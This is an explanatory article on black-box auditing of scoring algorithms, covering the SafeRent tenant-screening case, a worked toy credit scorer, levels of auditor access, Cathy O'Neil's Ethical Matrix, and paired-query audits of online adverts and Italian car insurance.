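# Black-Box Auditing of Scoring Algorithms

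## What it means to audit a scoring system from the outside

A scoring algorithm is a rule or statistical model that turns facts about a case into a number, which somebody uses to make a decision. Lenders score the risk that a borrower will default, landlords score would-be tenants, courts score the risk that someone will reoffend, and welfare offices score the risk of fraud. In a black-box audit, the auditor tries to judge such a system by the scores it produces, usually without being able to read the code. The auditor submits cases and records the results, or collects scores that real people have already received, to find out for whom the system fails and whether a score would change if only one particular fact were different.

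The people with the most reason to question a score often can see very little of how it works. In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts, and got an email saying that a "third party service" had denied her tenancy. Her score from SafeRent Solutions was below the minimum, which a news report in the AI Incident Database puts at 443, and nobody told her how SafeRent had calculated it. She sent references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not take appeals and could not override the result. She later led a class action, which SafeRent settled without admitting fault, as Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*.

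Her lawyers had to piece together the mechanism alleged in the *Amended complaint* (Louis, Douglas and the Community Action Agency of Somerville, 2022), largely from marketing material and landlords' emails. According to the complaint, a formula with undisclosed weights turns inputs including credit history, debts unrelated to renting, and past evictions into a score between 200 and 800. The landlord cannot change the formula, but picks a cut-off in consultation with SafeRent, say 500, and declines anybody below it. Some landlords make an exception for applicants just under the cut-off, say 450 to 499, whom they accept but commonly ask for a bigger deposit.

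It matters whether an audit covers the inputs, the score, the cut-off or the decision. SafeRent argued in court that it should not be liable because it only scored people and landlords made the decisions. The judge let the claims go ahead. The distinction does have some merit, though. A formula that takes ten points off one group's scores changes no decisions if a landlord's cut-off is far below everyone's score, but it can change many if the cut-off is near the middle of the scores. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

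A dispute over a much smaller sum reached the EU's highest court. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked the firm for her score, it gave her one that looked excellent, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, and withheld the rest as a trade secret. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) announced its ruling that she was entitled to learn which of her data the firm had used, and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it might be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to what a black-box auditor tries to find out.

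### A toy scorer

Audit methods are easier to follow on a system whose workings are in plain view. Take a lender that scores applicants on just two inputs:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.6 (if the applicant lives in district B)

If *p* is the probability of default, the odds of default are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which means one default for every four loans repaid. The log-odds are zero when the probability of default is 50% and negative when it is lower. Many risk models add up their inputs on this scale because the sum can be any number and still convert to a probability between 0 and 1. If *L* is the log-odds, then *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

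An applicant in district A with one missed payment has *L* = −2 + 0.8 = −1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32, the probability is 1/4.32, or 23.1%. For the same applicant in district B, *L* is −0.6 and the probability is 35.4%.

| Missed payments | District A, log-odds | District A, probability | District B, log-odds | District B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| 1 | −1.2 | 23.1% | −0.6 | 35.4% |
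| 2 | −0.4 | 40.1% | 0.2 | 55.0% |

The district adds 0.6 to the log-odds in every row. In probabilities, this adds 7.9 percentage points for an applicant with a clean record, 12.3 for one with a single missed payment and 14.9 for one with two. Whether the district's effect is constant depends on the scale, so an auditor who reports an effect has to say which scale it is on.

If the lender declines anybody with a probability of 30% or more, every applicant with a clean record gets a loan and nobody with two missed payments does. The district determines the outcome only for applicants with exactly one missed payment.

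### Testing without a specification

The phrase "black box" is older than algorithm audits. Software engineers use black-box testing to check a program without looking at its source code. The tester works from a specification, a document that states what the program should do. If a payroll program should multiply hours by the hourly wage, then 40 hours at $15 must return $600, and a program that returns $580 has a bug. The tester can ignore how the program works because the right answer can be worked out from the specification beforehand.

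An auditor sends the toy scorer an applicant from district B with one missed payment and gets 35.4%. This is correct as software, since it is what the formula yields. Any objection would be that the formula should not contain the 0.6, and no single output can establish that. The auditor has to bring a standard from elsewhere, such as a statute, the maker's own promises, or records of who later repaid, and then argue that it is the right standard for this system.

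*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conformity assessments, which test a system against a written standard or regulation, from audits by researchers and civil society, which aim to prevent or uncover harm. An auditor of the second kind must first decide which harms count. *Examining the Black Box*, from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, notes that there are few standard benchmarks for bias, so a bias audit needs a concrete hypothesis to test. An audit that finds no gender bias doesn't rule out other kinds of discrimination. The auditor must also choose how to measure fairness. *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and warns that an auditor can't expect to satisfy them all at once.

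*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an effective external audit to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. That is reasonable where a regulator has already fixed the criteria, but in the SafeRent case the criteria were disputed. The plaintiffs argued that credit history could not justify turning away voucher-holders, because public housing authorities pay, on average, more than 73% of a voucher-holder's rent straight to the landlord. That argument is about what the score ought to measure, so an auditor could not have found or refuted it by sending SafeRent test applicants, however many they sent.

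### What the auditor gets to see

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the scoring system returns. The table below lists levels of access from least to most, using the two toy applicants with one missed payment each.

| Access | What the auditor learns about the pair |
|---|---|
| Past records only | Whatever real applicants received; the file may contain no such pair |
| Decisions only | District A: accept. District B: decline |
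| Scores | 23.1% and 35.4% |
| Log-odds | −1.2 and −0.6 |
| Internals | The formula, with its −2, 0.8 and 0.6 |

An auditor who sees only decisions, and happens to test applicants with clean records, will find no difference between the districts and may conclude that there is none. Scores show the difference in every row, and log-odds also show that it is 0.6 each time. An auditor can compute log-odds from exact probabilities, but not from a number on a scale like SafeRent's 200 to 800 without the conversion formula.

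Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use similar levels of access: first the model's prediction, then the raw score, then the hidden layers of a neural network, starting from the layer nearest the output. They found that extra queries helped more than deeper access for measuring a gap between two groups. Cen and Alur liken query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "white-box" for full access to the internals and "grey-box" for levels between that and query access. They think queries alone are not enough, whereas Cen and Alur defend query access as the minimum that every auditor should have.

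Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers materials such as training data, documentation and internal test results. It doesn't fit on the ladder because it concerns how developers made the system. It can be very useful for deciding what to test. But as Cen and Alur stress, developers can train many different models on the same data, so this access cannot replace examining the particular model in use.

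Outsiders have often had only past records, the top row of the table, or less. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) collects several cases. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowances using only summary tables that counted right and wrong predictions for each gender. It could neither query the model nor see the inputs, but its figures still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. For its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for the risk of reoffending, the news organisation ProPublica had individual records from a public records request. When the French group La Quadrature du Net examined the family allowance fund's fraud score in 2023, it had no records to compare and no way to query the model. It built a replica and ran invented claimants through it,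 which leaves open how closely the replica matched the original.

### Chosen cases and past records

The largest difference in the table is between the top row and the rows below it. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) formally describes a query audit, in which the auditor submits a request *x* to a target algorithm *A*, as any user could, and records the result *A*(*x*). Because the auditor chooses *x*, they can run a paired query, sending two requests that are identical except for one input. Any difference between the results must then come from that input, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same request. The auditor can also test cases that have never come up, even before anyone has put the system to use.

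In a records audit, the inputs *x* come from whoever applied, so the auditor can't choose them. Suppose the toy lender hands over a file of 200 past applicants, 100 from each district. In district A, 80 have a clean record and 20 have one missed payment; in district B, 40 have a clean record and 60 have one missed payment. The average score is 14.2% in district A and 29.2% in district B, a gap of 15 points, but the district adds at most 12.3 points to any single applicant's score. The rest of the gap arises because more applicants in district B have missed a payment. The auditor has to separate the two influences by calculation, whereas a paired query would have separated them by design.

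Unlike invented cases, records show real people in the proportions in which they apply. A pair of queries can establish that living in district B takes 12.3 points off an applicant's score, but not whether this affects ten people or ten thousand. Under New York's rules, according to Cen and Alur, an auditor must use historical data from actual use of the hiring tool. The auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and with a published explanation of where the test data came from. It is best to have both records and invented cases. Lum and Isaac came close to this in their 2016 audit of PredPol, a system that forecasts crime for the police. According to Zaccour and colleagues, Lum and Isaac fed the model police records and compared its outputs using a synthetic population.

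Much of the literature on algorithm audits is about a different task, observing what a platform shows its users. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists techniques for this, including creating fake accounts ("sock puppets") and recruiting volunteers, as in the Who Targets Me project, whose browser extension collects the political ads they see. Researchers have little control over the input in these audits, because what appears in a feed can depend on months of clicks, on other users and on the time of day. The output is a selection of posts rather than a score for a person. A credit score, by contrast, is calculated from a form with a fixed set of fields. When a company puts such a form on a public website and returns a quote, a "scraping audit", in which a program fills in the form repeatedly, amounts to a query audit.

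### Who audits

Auditors are usually labelled first-party, second-party or third-party. Hartmann and colleagues reserve "first-party" for audits inside the organisation that built the system. A second-party auditor is a contractor, such as a consulting company. Third-party auditors are researchers, journalists, regulators and campaign groups that have no contract with the maker.

Other writers classify auditors differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines the second party as the maker's contractual counterparty, such as a public body buying an AI product, or someone that counterparty hires. It also notes that work by journalists and academics isn't conventionally considered auditing. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* calls independent auditors who work alongside the developers "internal", while Cen and Alur call an auditor hired by the company "external".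 Readers can learn more from who paid for an audit and what the auditor could see than from its label.

Auditors with more access to a scoring system also tend to have stronger reasons to keep quiet about what they find. An in-house team can normally look at whatever it likes. A hired firm gets data from the developers, who can also check its results. An outsider gets much less and sometimes must improvise. When Eticas audited VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, it could not obtain the database, so it used a public record of homicide victims and worked through a charity to reach women who had suffered violence.

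However, outside auditors are not always limited to black-box access. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) treats the auditor's relation to the maker and the auditor's level of access as separate dimensions. A company can run a black-box test on its own product, and an outsider with legal powers can obtain internal information. American attorneys general can subpoena code and data. Koulish and Evans, researchers who audited the risk tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2021, got individual records through court orders.

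### Protected groups and proxies

Most audits of scoring systems compare groups of people. A protected group is one defined by a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex. The protected characteristics vary from place to place. In the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs brought some claims on behalf of Black and Hispanic voucher-holders. They also brought claims of source-of-income discrimination on behalf of voucher-holders of every race.

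The toy scorer has no input for race, but it can still discriminate by race. Suppose that a protected group makes up 80% of the applicants in district B and 20% of those in district A, that each district sends the same number of applicants, and that all of them have missed one payment. The average score is then 33.0% for members of the group and 25.6% for everybody else. With the cut-off at 30%, the lender declines 80% of the group and 20% of the others. The district is a proxy, which is an input that carries information about group membership without naming the group.

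A proxy may not look like one, and it may also be a sensible predictor. Lenders have an obvious reason to care about missed payments, but these would also be a proxy if one group had missed more of them. The SafeRent plaintiffs made a similar complaint about credit history, citing the lower median credit scores of Black and Hispanic applicants. Bedayn reports that one of their lawyers, Christine Webber, said the data could have "the same effect as if you told it to discriminate intentionally".

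Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured the effect on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. One of the models was a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale as the toy scorer does. Alcarva left the sensitive characteristics out of it, but the favourable-decision rate for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was still only 0.67 times the comparison group's rate. A neural network predicted default more accurately on the same applications, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58.

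## Turning a plain question into something to measure

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* and runs the auditing firm ORCAA, starts an audit by asking "for whom does this fail?" The answer can reveal problems that overall accuracy, which a developer would more naturally ask about, does not. For example, a credit model that is right about 95% of applicants may make most of its mistakes about one kind of applicant. *Auditing as policy* (2023), O'Neil's note for the OECD's competition committee, explains how to turn her question into a measurement.

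The answer depends on who uses the score and what for. O'Neil's example is a risk score for type 2 diabetes. A doctor can use it to keep a patient well, while an employer could use it as a pretext for not hiring the same person. The patient would worry that the score might miss a real risk, and the job applicant would worry that the employer has it at all. O'Neil therefore begins her 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, *Dealing with High Impact AI*, by specifying a "use case", meaning where, when and how somebody uses the system, on whom, and for which decision.

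### The Ethical Matrix

ORCAA lists the possible failures in a table called the Ethical Matrix, which it based on a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. Each row is a group of stakeholders, or people the system could affect, and each column is a concern. The company that built the system also gets a row. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that the auditors describe the system in simple terms to representatives of each group, then ask how it could succeed, how it could fail them, and what harm would follow if it did. If part of a group has different concerns, it gets its own row, as darker-skinned people might in an audit of facial recognition.

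The auditors then colour each cell red, yellow or green. Red means the stakeholder could suffer grave harm or the system breaks a hard constraint, such as a law against discrimination. Yellow means the system raises some ethical worry. Green means it meets the stakeholder's aims and raises no worries. To judge severity, the auditors consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, using existing data where they can.

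The article's example is a payments company whose algorithm reviews every transaction and flags those most likely to be fraudulent. A flag blocks the payment and freezes the customer's account.

| | The algorithm flags an honest payment | The algorithm misses a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major headache: blocked payment, frozen account | Indifferent |
| Payments company | Moderate worry: lost business, complaints | Harmed |

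Under ORCAA's rules, the company's moderate worry gets a yellow cell. The customers' problem is harder to colour because a frozen account is a nuisance to somebody with a second bank card but could gravely harm somebody whose rent is due that day. The auditor therefore needs to know how many honest customers the company freezes out and for how long. Missed fraud could be yellow or red for the company, depending on the losses.

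The "indifferent" cell is right only for customers who have nothing to do with the fraud. Customers whose stolen cards were used probably need a third row. The table also shows a conflict of interest. Flagging more payments catches more fraud but blocks more honest customers, and the company chooses how many to flag even though false flags hurt it less than they hurt those customers.

### From a worry to a number

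O'Neil's OECD note divides the design of an audit policy into three steps. The first is to list the possible harms, each as a statement that it "would be a problem" if some group X did worse than others on some outcome Y. X is often a group that the law protects, and Y is often something the law regulates, such as access to credit. For the toy lender, one entry might read, "It would be a problem if applicants from the protected group had a lower approval rate than other applicants with the same number of missed payments." An auditor can test this claim, while "the model is unfair" is too vague to test. The list can get long, and O'Neil approves of how the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, so that the most dangerous come first.

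The second step is to choose a metric for each harm. O'Neil imagines a hiring algorithm that gives each candidate a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts candidates into low, medium and high tiers. Managers then choose people to interview from these tiers. To check for bias against women, the auditor could compare women's and men's average scores, the share of each group in each tier, or the share of each group that gets an interview.

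Average scores, shares in the high tier and interview rates can easily give different answers about which group does better. Suppose ten women all score 69, five men score 80 and another five men score 50, and the high tier starts at 70. The women have the higher average, 69 to the men's 65, but half the men are in the high tier and none of the women are. Interview rates also depend on the managers. If they interview only the high tier, five men and no women get interviews. If they read the whole list and invite four of each, the gap in interviews disappears, although the algorithm still puts no women in the high tier. An auditor of the algorithm would want to know about the tiers, while a woman looking for a job would care mostly about the interviews.

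All three metrics require the auditor to know each candidate's gender. Organisations often don't collect such data, especially where discrimination is illegal, so the auditor may have to survey the candidates, merge in another dataset or guess each candidate's gender. Auditors can also easily end up measuring what the data allow rather than what people were worried about. To guard against this, a 2021 paper in Big Data & Society describes an audit framework with a "relevancy matrix" that connects each metric to the stakeholder interests it is relevant to.

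O'Neil prefers to track several metrics because a company can game a single one. In finance she worked on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95% of days. She recalled in *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (Super Data Science Podcast, 2026) that a trader could keep that figure low by taking risks that would show up only on the other 5%. She compares a good set of metrics to an aeroplane's cockpit, with a dial for each serious risk.

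The third step is to set the reporting rules: who must have an audit and how often, who may carry it out, who reads the report, what result counts as unacceptable, and what happens then. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a presentation to the California Assembly, describes all three steps in a settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements. The harm was that Meta showed housing ads unequally by race and gender. The metric compares the people eligible to see an ad with the people who saw it, using the "earth mover's distance", which is how much of one distribution would have to shift to match the other. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 40% of the actual one, the distance is 10 percentage points. The settlement's targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks them.

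### The questions auditors ask

Most audits of scoring systems address a few common questions, which need different data. The examples below use the toy lender, which scores applicants on missed payments and district.

| Question | Data it needs | For the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score move if one fact changes? | Paired queries | Does the same applicant score worse in district B? |
| Do groups score differently? | Scores and group membership for many people | Is the average score worse for the protected group? |
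| Is there an accepted reason for the difference? | The same, plus each person's allowed factors | Does the gap remain among people with equally many missed payments? |
| Who is wrongly scored? | Scores, group membership and outcome data | Which applicants with high risk scores would in fact have repaid? |
| Does the score predict what it claims to? | Scores and outcome data | Do about 23% of borrowers with a score of 23% default? |
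| Which inputs drive the score? | Many varied queries, or records with inputs and scores | How much do missed payments matter compared with the district? |
| Does it jump or run the wrong way anywhere? | Queries that change one input in small steps, and knowledge of the right direction | Does another missed payment ever lower the risk? |

An auditor can answer the first, sixth and seventh questions with invented applicants. The others concern real people. An auditor cannot learn from queries whether a borrower repaid, and the toy lender has no outcome data for the people it turned down. An allowed factor, in the third row, is a characteristic that people accept as a fair reason for scores to differ. Which factors to allow is a policy decision, and ORCAA has a procedure for making it called Explainable Fairness.

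The last question is the least familiar. Liu and Yang (2026) made it concrete in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, where they trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies under-scored a subgroup by subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds for patients who met two or three conditions, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, around its usual value. The rest had an implausible step, where the log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 once a patient's age, blood pressure or time since the stroke passed a cut-off.

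They then asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to find problems using queries alone and to report each one in a form that a program could check. For a subgroup, it had to give the conditions and the size of the error; for a reversal, the name of the input; and for a step, the input, the cut-off and the size. A remark that the scoring model "handles older patients oddly" would have been useless because a program could not check it. Queries could not show whether a factor should raise or lower the score, so that knowledge came from medical research on stroke.

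The table is not a universal checklist, and O'Neil thinks there can't be one, because the possible harms depend on the use. According to the summary of a podcast episode by Frazier and O'Neil (2026), *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*, audits can create a false sense of security. An auditor who picks the second question because the data are available, and finds no gap between groups, has learned nothing about whether the score predicts anything.

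### A payday lender and its rules

While writing her book, O'Neil worked for the Illinois attorney general on a case against a payday lender. It was one of her first audits, though it involved no scoring algorithm. The state capped interest at 36% a year, but the lender also made its customers buy an insurance product. By her account on the Super Data Science Podcast, employees who had to testify claimed to have forgotten how the business ran, but she could work out the rules from the data. With the insurance included, the loans cost more than 500% a year. She could also show that the product didn't really act as insurance, because it was never used. She put the result in a graph, which she says persuaded the judge that the lender had to pay its customers back, and then helped work out the restitution.

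O'Neil did not name the lender, but her details match the attorney general's 2014 suit against All Credit Lenders over an "account protection" fee, which ended in a $3.5 million settlement, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

On a hypothetical one-month loan of $200, interest at 36% a year comes to $6. If the lender adds a compulsory fee of $80, the borrower pays $86 to borrow $200 for a month, which is 43% a month or 516% a year. O'Neil was frustrated that the metric was gone once the case ended. She thinks lenders should have to publish such a figure every quarter. In July 2026 she was pleased that Illinois and Connecticut had passed laws, due to take effect in 2027, that call for audits of AI systems.

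O'Neil regards the lender as "essentially an algorithm" because it followed rules, and she describes her work as auditing bureaucracies. This seems a sensible way to look at many scoring systems. Mary Louis, for example, faced a landlord's cut-off and a management company that took no appeals, as well as SafeRent's formula. It also suggests comparing the algorithm with the people it replaces, which auditors of software might not think to do. O'Neil recommends running both in parallel before switching. The officials who adopted a notorious score for American teachers, which was close to a random number, skipped this step, she says, because they could not agree on how to evaluate teachers in the first place.

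She also argues that most algorithmic harm is statistical and therefore much easier to prove for a group than for one person. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply for jobs, and the employer interviews 24% of the women and 30% of the men. At the men's rate, another 60 women would have had interviews. But 760 women didn't get one, and nobody can tell which 60 of them lost out because of the bias. Each can claim only about an 8% chance that she was one of the 60. Restitution therefore usually goes to the whole class of people the system could have harmed.

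That is true for an auditor with only past records, but not always for one with query access. With a paired query, an auditor can prove that the toy lender turned down a particular applicant, a woman from district B with one missed payment, because of her district. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same idea to every decision of a hiring system. The auditor scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with the proxies for protected characteristics neutralised. The method can only detect proxies that someone has listed. If nobody suspects the district, both queries return the same score and the audit misses the reason the applicant was turned down.

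### Systems with too many uses

O'Neil concedes that her approach works much better for a hiring algorithm than for ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. A hiring algorithm makes one kind of decision about one kind of person. A general chatbot has so many users and uses that nobody could list all the ways it might fail. She says such systems are not auditable, "at least not comprehensively". She would instead pick the most serious harms to particular groups, such as disordered eating among teenagers, and deal with them one by one. ORCAA offers audits of generative AI, but each covers a specific use.

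*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* applies this approach to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down in May 2023 after it gave harmful diet advice. ORCAA's matrix for Tessa has two red cells, one for toxic advice to users with eating disorders and the other for the loss of the association's reputation. The article claims that an audit could have prevented the failure. The example only partly supports this claim, because ORCAA drew up the matrix afterwards and imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone. Still, people with eating disorders would very likely have mentioned bad diet advice if someone had asked them.

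### Who chooses the questions

The contents of the matrix depend on whom the auditor asks. According to DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*, O'Neil has said that "the matrix shows you who is in power" and that it might not be a perfect approach. The auditor's interests also matter. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) warns that a market in expert audits may encourage auditors not to challenge the status quo. O'Neil says some of her competitors will write whatever the client wants to hear for a low fee. She wants auditors to publish their methods and code even when the results stay private.

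Ordinary people might choose the questions instead. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to each assess up to three of 13 government systems. Participants read how a system worked and answered questions such as whether the model might leave something out, what a mistake could lead to, and which groups it might harm. They also rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy production. The ratings broadly agreed with the researchers' own assessments of severity.

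The participants' priorities were less clear. The groups they thought a system might harm were often not the ones they would focus on when trying to limit bias. About 74% rejected the idea that AI should base decisions only on objective data, but nearly half agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals, without regard to what people need. The participants judged short descriptions and never tested a system. Their answers could help an auditor fill in the rows and columns of a matrix, but someone would still have to turn those answers into metrics.

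*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference workshop in which 16 queer participants examined four types of system, including one that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. A standard audit might compare how often the system wrongly removes different people's pictures. The participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and by whose norms. If the definition covers an ordinary photograph of a drag performer, removing the photograph counts as correct, and an audit of error rates will not detect a problem. For all four types of system, the participants traced harms to how people had defined the problem and collected the data. The evidence is thin, as Pranav and colleagues acknowledge. The groups had only 30 minutes to analyse the systems, the worksheets may have steered them towards similar findings, and there was no technical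 audit of the same systems for comparison.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, turn the same complaint into an objection to audits generally. An audit usually begins after an institution has chosen its goal. A welfare agency's fraud score could have the same error rates for every group and still serve a punitive policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the danger "bias laundering": a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, an auditor checks the system against it, and the choice returns to the public with the authority of an audit. They would have every important audit answer four questions:

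- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and the costs of appealing?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

The objection does apply to O'Neil's method. Her first step takes the use case as fixed, and *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* leaves it to an organisation's leaders to decide whether to use AI at all. O'Neil believes it is unconstitutional for judges to use risk scores in sentencing, but she could not have reached that view by measuring how the scores treat different groups.

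However, the main example in Ragnedda and Ruiu's article partly counts against their argument. An American health algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their medical need. Researchers exposed the mistake by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were, which is a kind of audit. With the right data, an auditor can discover that a score measures the wrong thing, but can't measure whether an agency ought to be scoring people for fraud at all.

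Only the third of the four questions can be answered mainly from scores and records. An auditor could test the fourth by following some appeals, but the first two require documents and contracts. Some audit methods already include such questions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) published one that covers a system's social impact, whether it is desirable, and what recourse people have. Ragnedda and Ruiu want to build their test into existing impact assessments and procurement reviews. That is probably the best place for it, because by the time an outsider can query a system, the institution has normally settled on its goal and signed the contract.

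## Changing one input to see whether the score moves

The most direct use of query access is the paired query, which shows whether a score would change if one fact about a person were different. One pair tells the auditor about one person, so an audit normally uses many:

1. Choose base cases that resemble the people who really apply.
2. Pick one input and two values of it to compare.
3. Send each case twice, once with each value, and record both scores.
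4. Subtract one score from the other for each case, then average the differences.
5. If the system can give different answers to the same query, send each case several times and average the answers. Send some pairs with no change at all, too, to see how large a difference arises by chance.

Write *f* for the score and *x*ᵢ for everything about case *i* except the input under test. For *n* base cases, the mean paired difference between districts A and B is

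*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(B, *x*ᵢ) − *f*(A, *x*ᵢ)]

where Σ means adding up over all *n* cases.

With the toy scorer, *D* is 0.6 in log-odds whichever applicants the auditor picks. In probabilities, it depends on the mix of applicants, because it is 7.9 percentage points for those with no missed payments and 12.3 for those with one. An auditor who sends only applicants with no missed payments will report 7.9 points, which is too low for everybody else.

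The toy lender's file of 200 past applicants, 120 with a clean record and 80 with one missed payment, is a sensible set of base cases. If the auditor resubmits all 200 as residents of district A, their average score is 16.4%. If the auditor resubmits them as residents of district B, it is 26.0%, so the mean paired difference is 9.6 points. The gap between the two districts' actual applicants was 15 points, but that included the effect of district B's extra missed payments.

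The method extends to inputs with more than two values. Suppose the auditor leaves everyone in their real district and sets everyone's missed payments to zero, then one, then two. The average scores are 15.9%, 29.3% and 47.6%. Plotted against the number of missed payments, they form a partial-dependence curve. Its height at a value *v* is

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*v*, *x*ᵢ)

which is the average score if everybody had the value *v* and kept their other characteristics. The vertical distance between two points on the curve is the mean paired difference between those two values.

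Since the curve is an average, it can be flat even when the input matters. If a scorer added ten points for half the applicants and took ten off for the other half, the two effects would cancel. An auditor should therefore look at the individual differences as well as their mean.

### From job applications to adverts

People used paired tests on people long before they used them on software. In 2002 Udo Enwerenezor, a dual Italian and Nigerian national and an adviser at an Italian non-profit, phoned a car insurer twice and gave a different nationality each time. He recalled in AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* that the price changed.

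The best-known tests of this kind use job applications. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. An employer who received the same CV under two names would probably notice, so such experiments have to compare averages across many employers, and they can seldom prove that a particular employer turned down a particular applicant because of a name. Software usually doesn't check for duplicates, so an auditor can send it the same application twice with only the name changed.

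Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, applied the idea to an algorithm after a search for her name brought up the advert "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advert came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records but had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral adverts from the same company, although it had arrest records under all three names.

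*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) studied adverts that appeared only for exact combinations of first name and surname, and probably only for real people. Sweeney therefore took 63 first names, mostly from earlier research including the 2004 experiment, and collected full names by searching for phrases such as "Ebony PhD". She then looked up 2,184 full names on two websites. Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced adverts suggesting an arrest in 81% to 86% of searches on one site and 92% to 95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figures were 23% to 29% and 0% to 60%. One exception was Dustin, a name given mostly to White babies, which produced arrest adverts in 81% of searches on one site and 100% on the other.

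These were not strict pairs, since the surnames varied along with the first names. The bigger gap in the evidence is that Sweeney's searches could not show what caused the pattern. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same advert text for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) points out that somebody may have targeted the adverts deliberately, or the public's searches and clicks may have produced the pattern.

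### Car insurance in Italy

The law rarely sets a standard that a paired query can test directly, but the rules for Italian car insurance come close. EU law forbids insurers to use gender in setting premiums, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator, IVASS, asked them to stop taking country of birth into account. Insurers may still ask for both on their forms. If they ignore the answers, as they should, changing either one will not change the price.

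Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, tested this on a popular comparison website in July 2020. They invented drivers by combining two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two annual mileages and six claims histories. They dropped the combinations that paired an 18-year-old with the more powerful car, because 18-year-olds may not drive it. The remaining 2,160 drivers received 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

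Prices can also change because an insurer updates its model or runs an experiment on visitors. Fabris and colleagues therefore grouped the queries into blocks of 12, one for each combination of gender and birthplace with everything else the same, and ran each block in random order, normally in a single session. They repeated a block's first query at the end as a control, but because of a design mistake they did this for only the last 71 of the 180 blocks.

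The first two columns of figures below show their results for birthplace, as the median difference in yearly price from an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The other two columns come from a repeat of the audit in January 2024. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues ran 7,680 queries for it and reported the results in *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025). "Five cheapest" means the average of the five lowest quotes.

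| Birthplace | 2020, cheapest quote | 2020, five cheapest | 2024, cheapest quote | 2024, five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | €10 | €7 | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €27 | €53 | €29 | €113 |
| Romania | €17 | €39 | not tested | not tested |
| Ghana | €57 | €84 | not tested | not tested |
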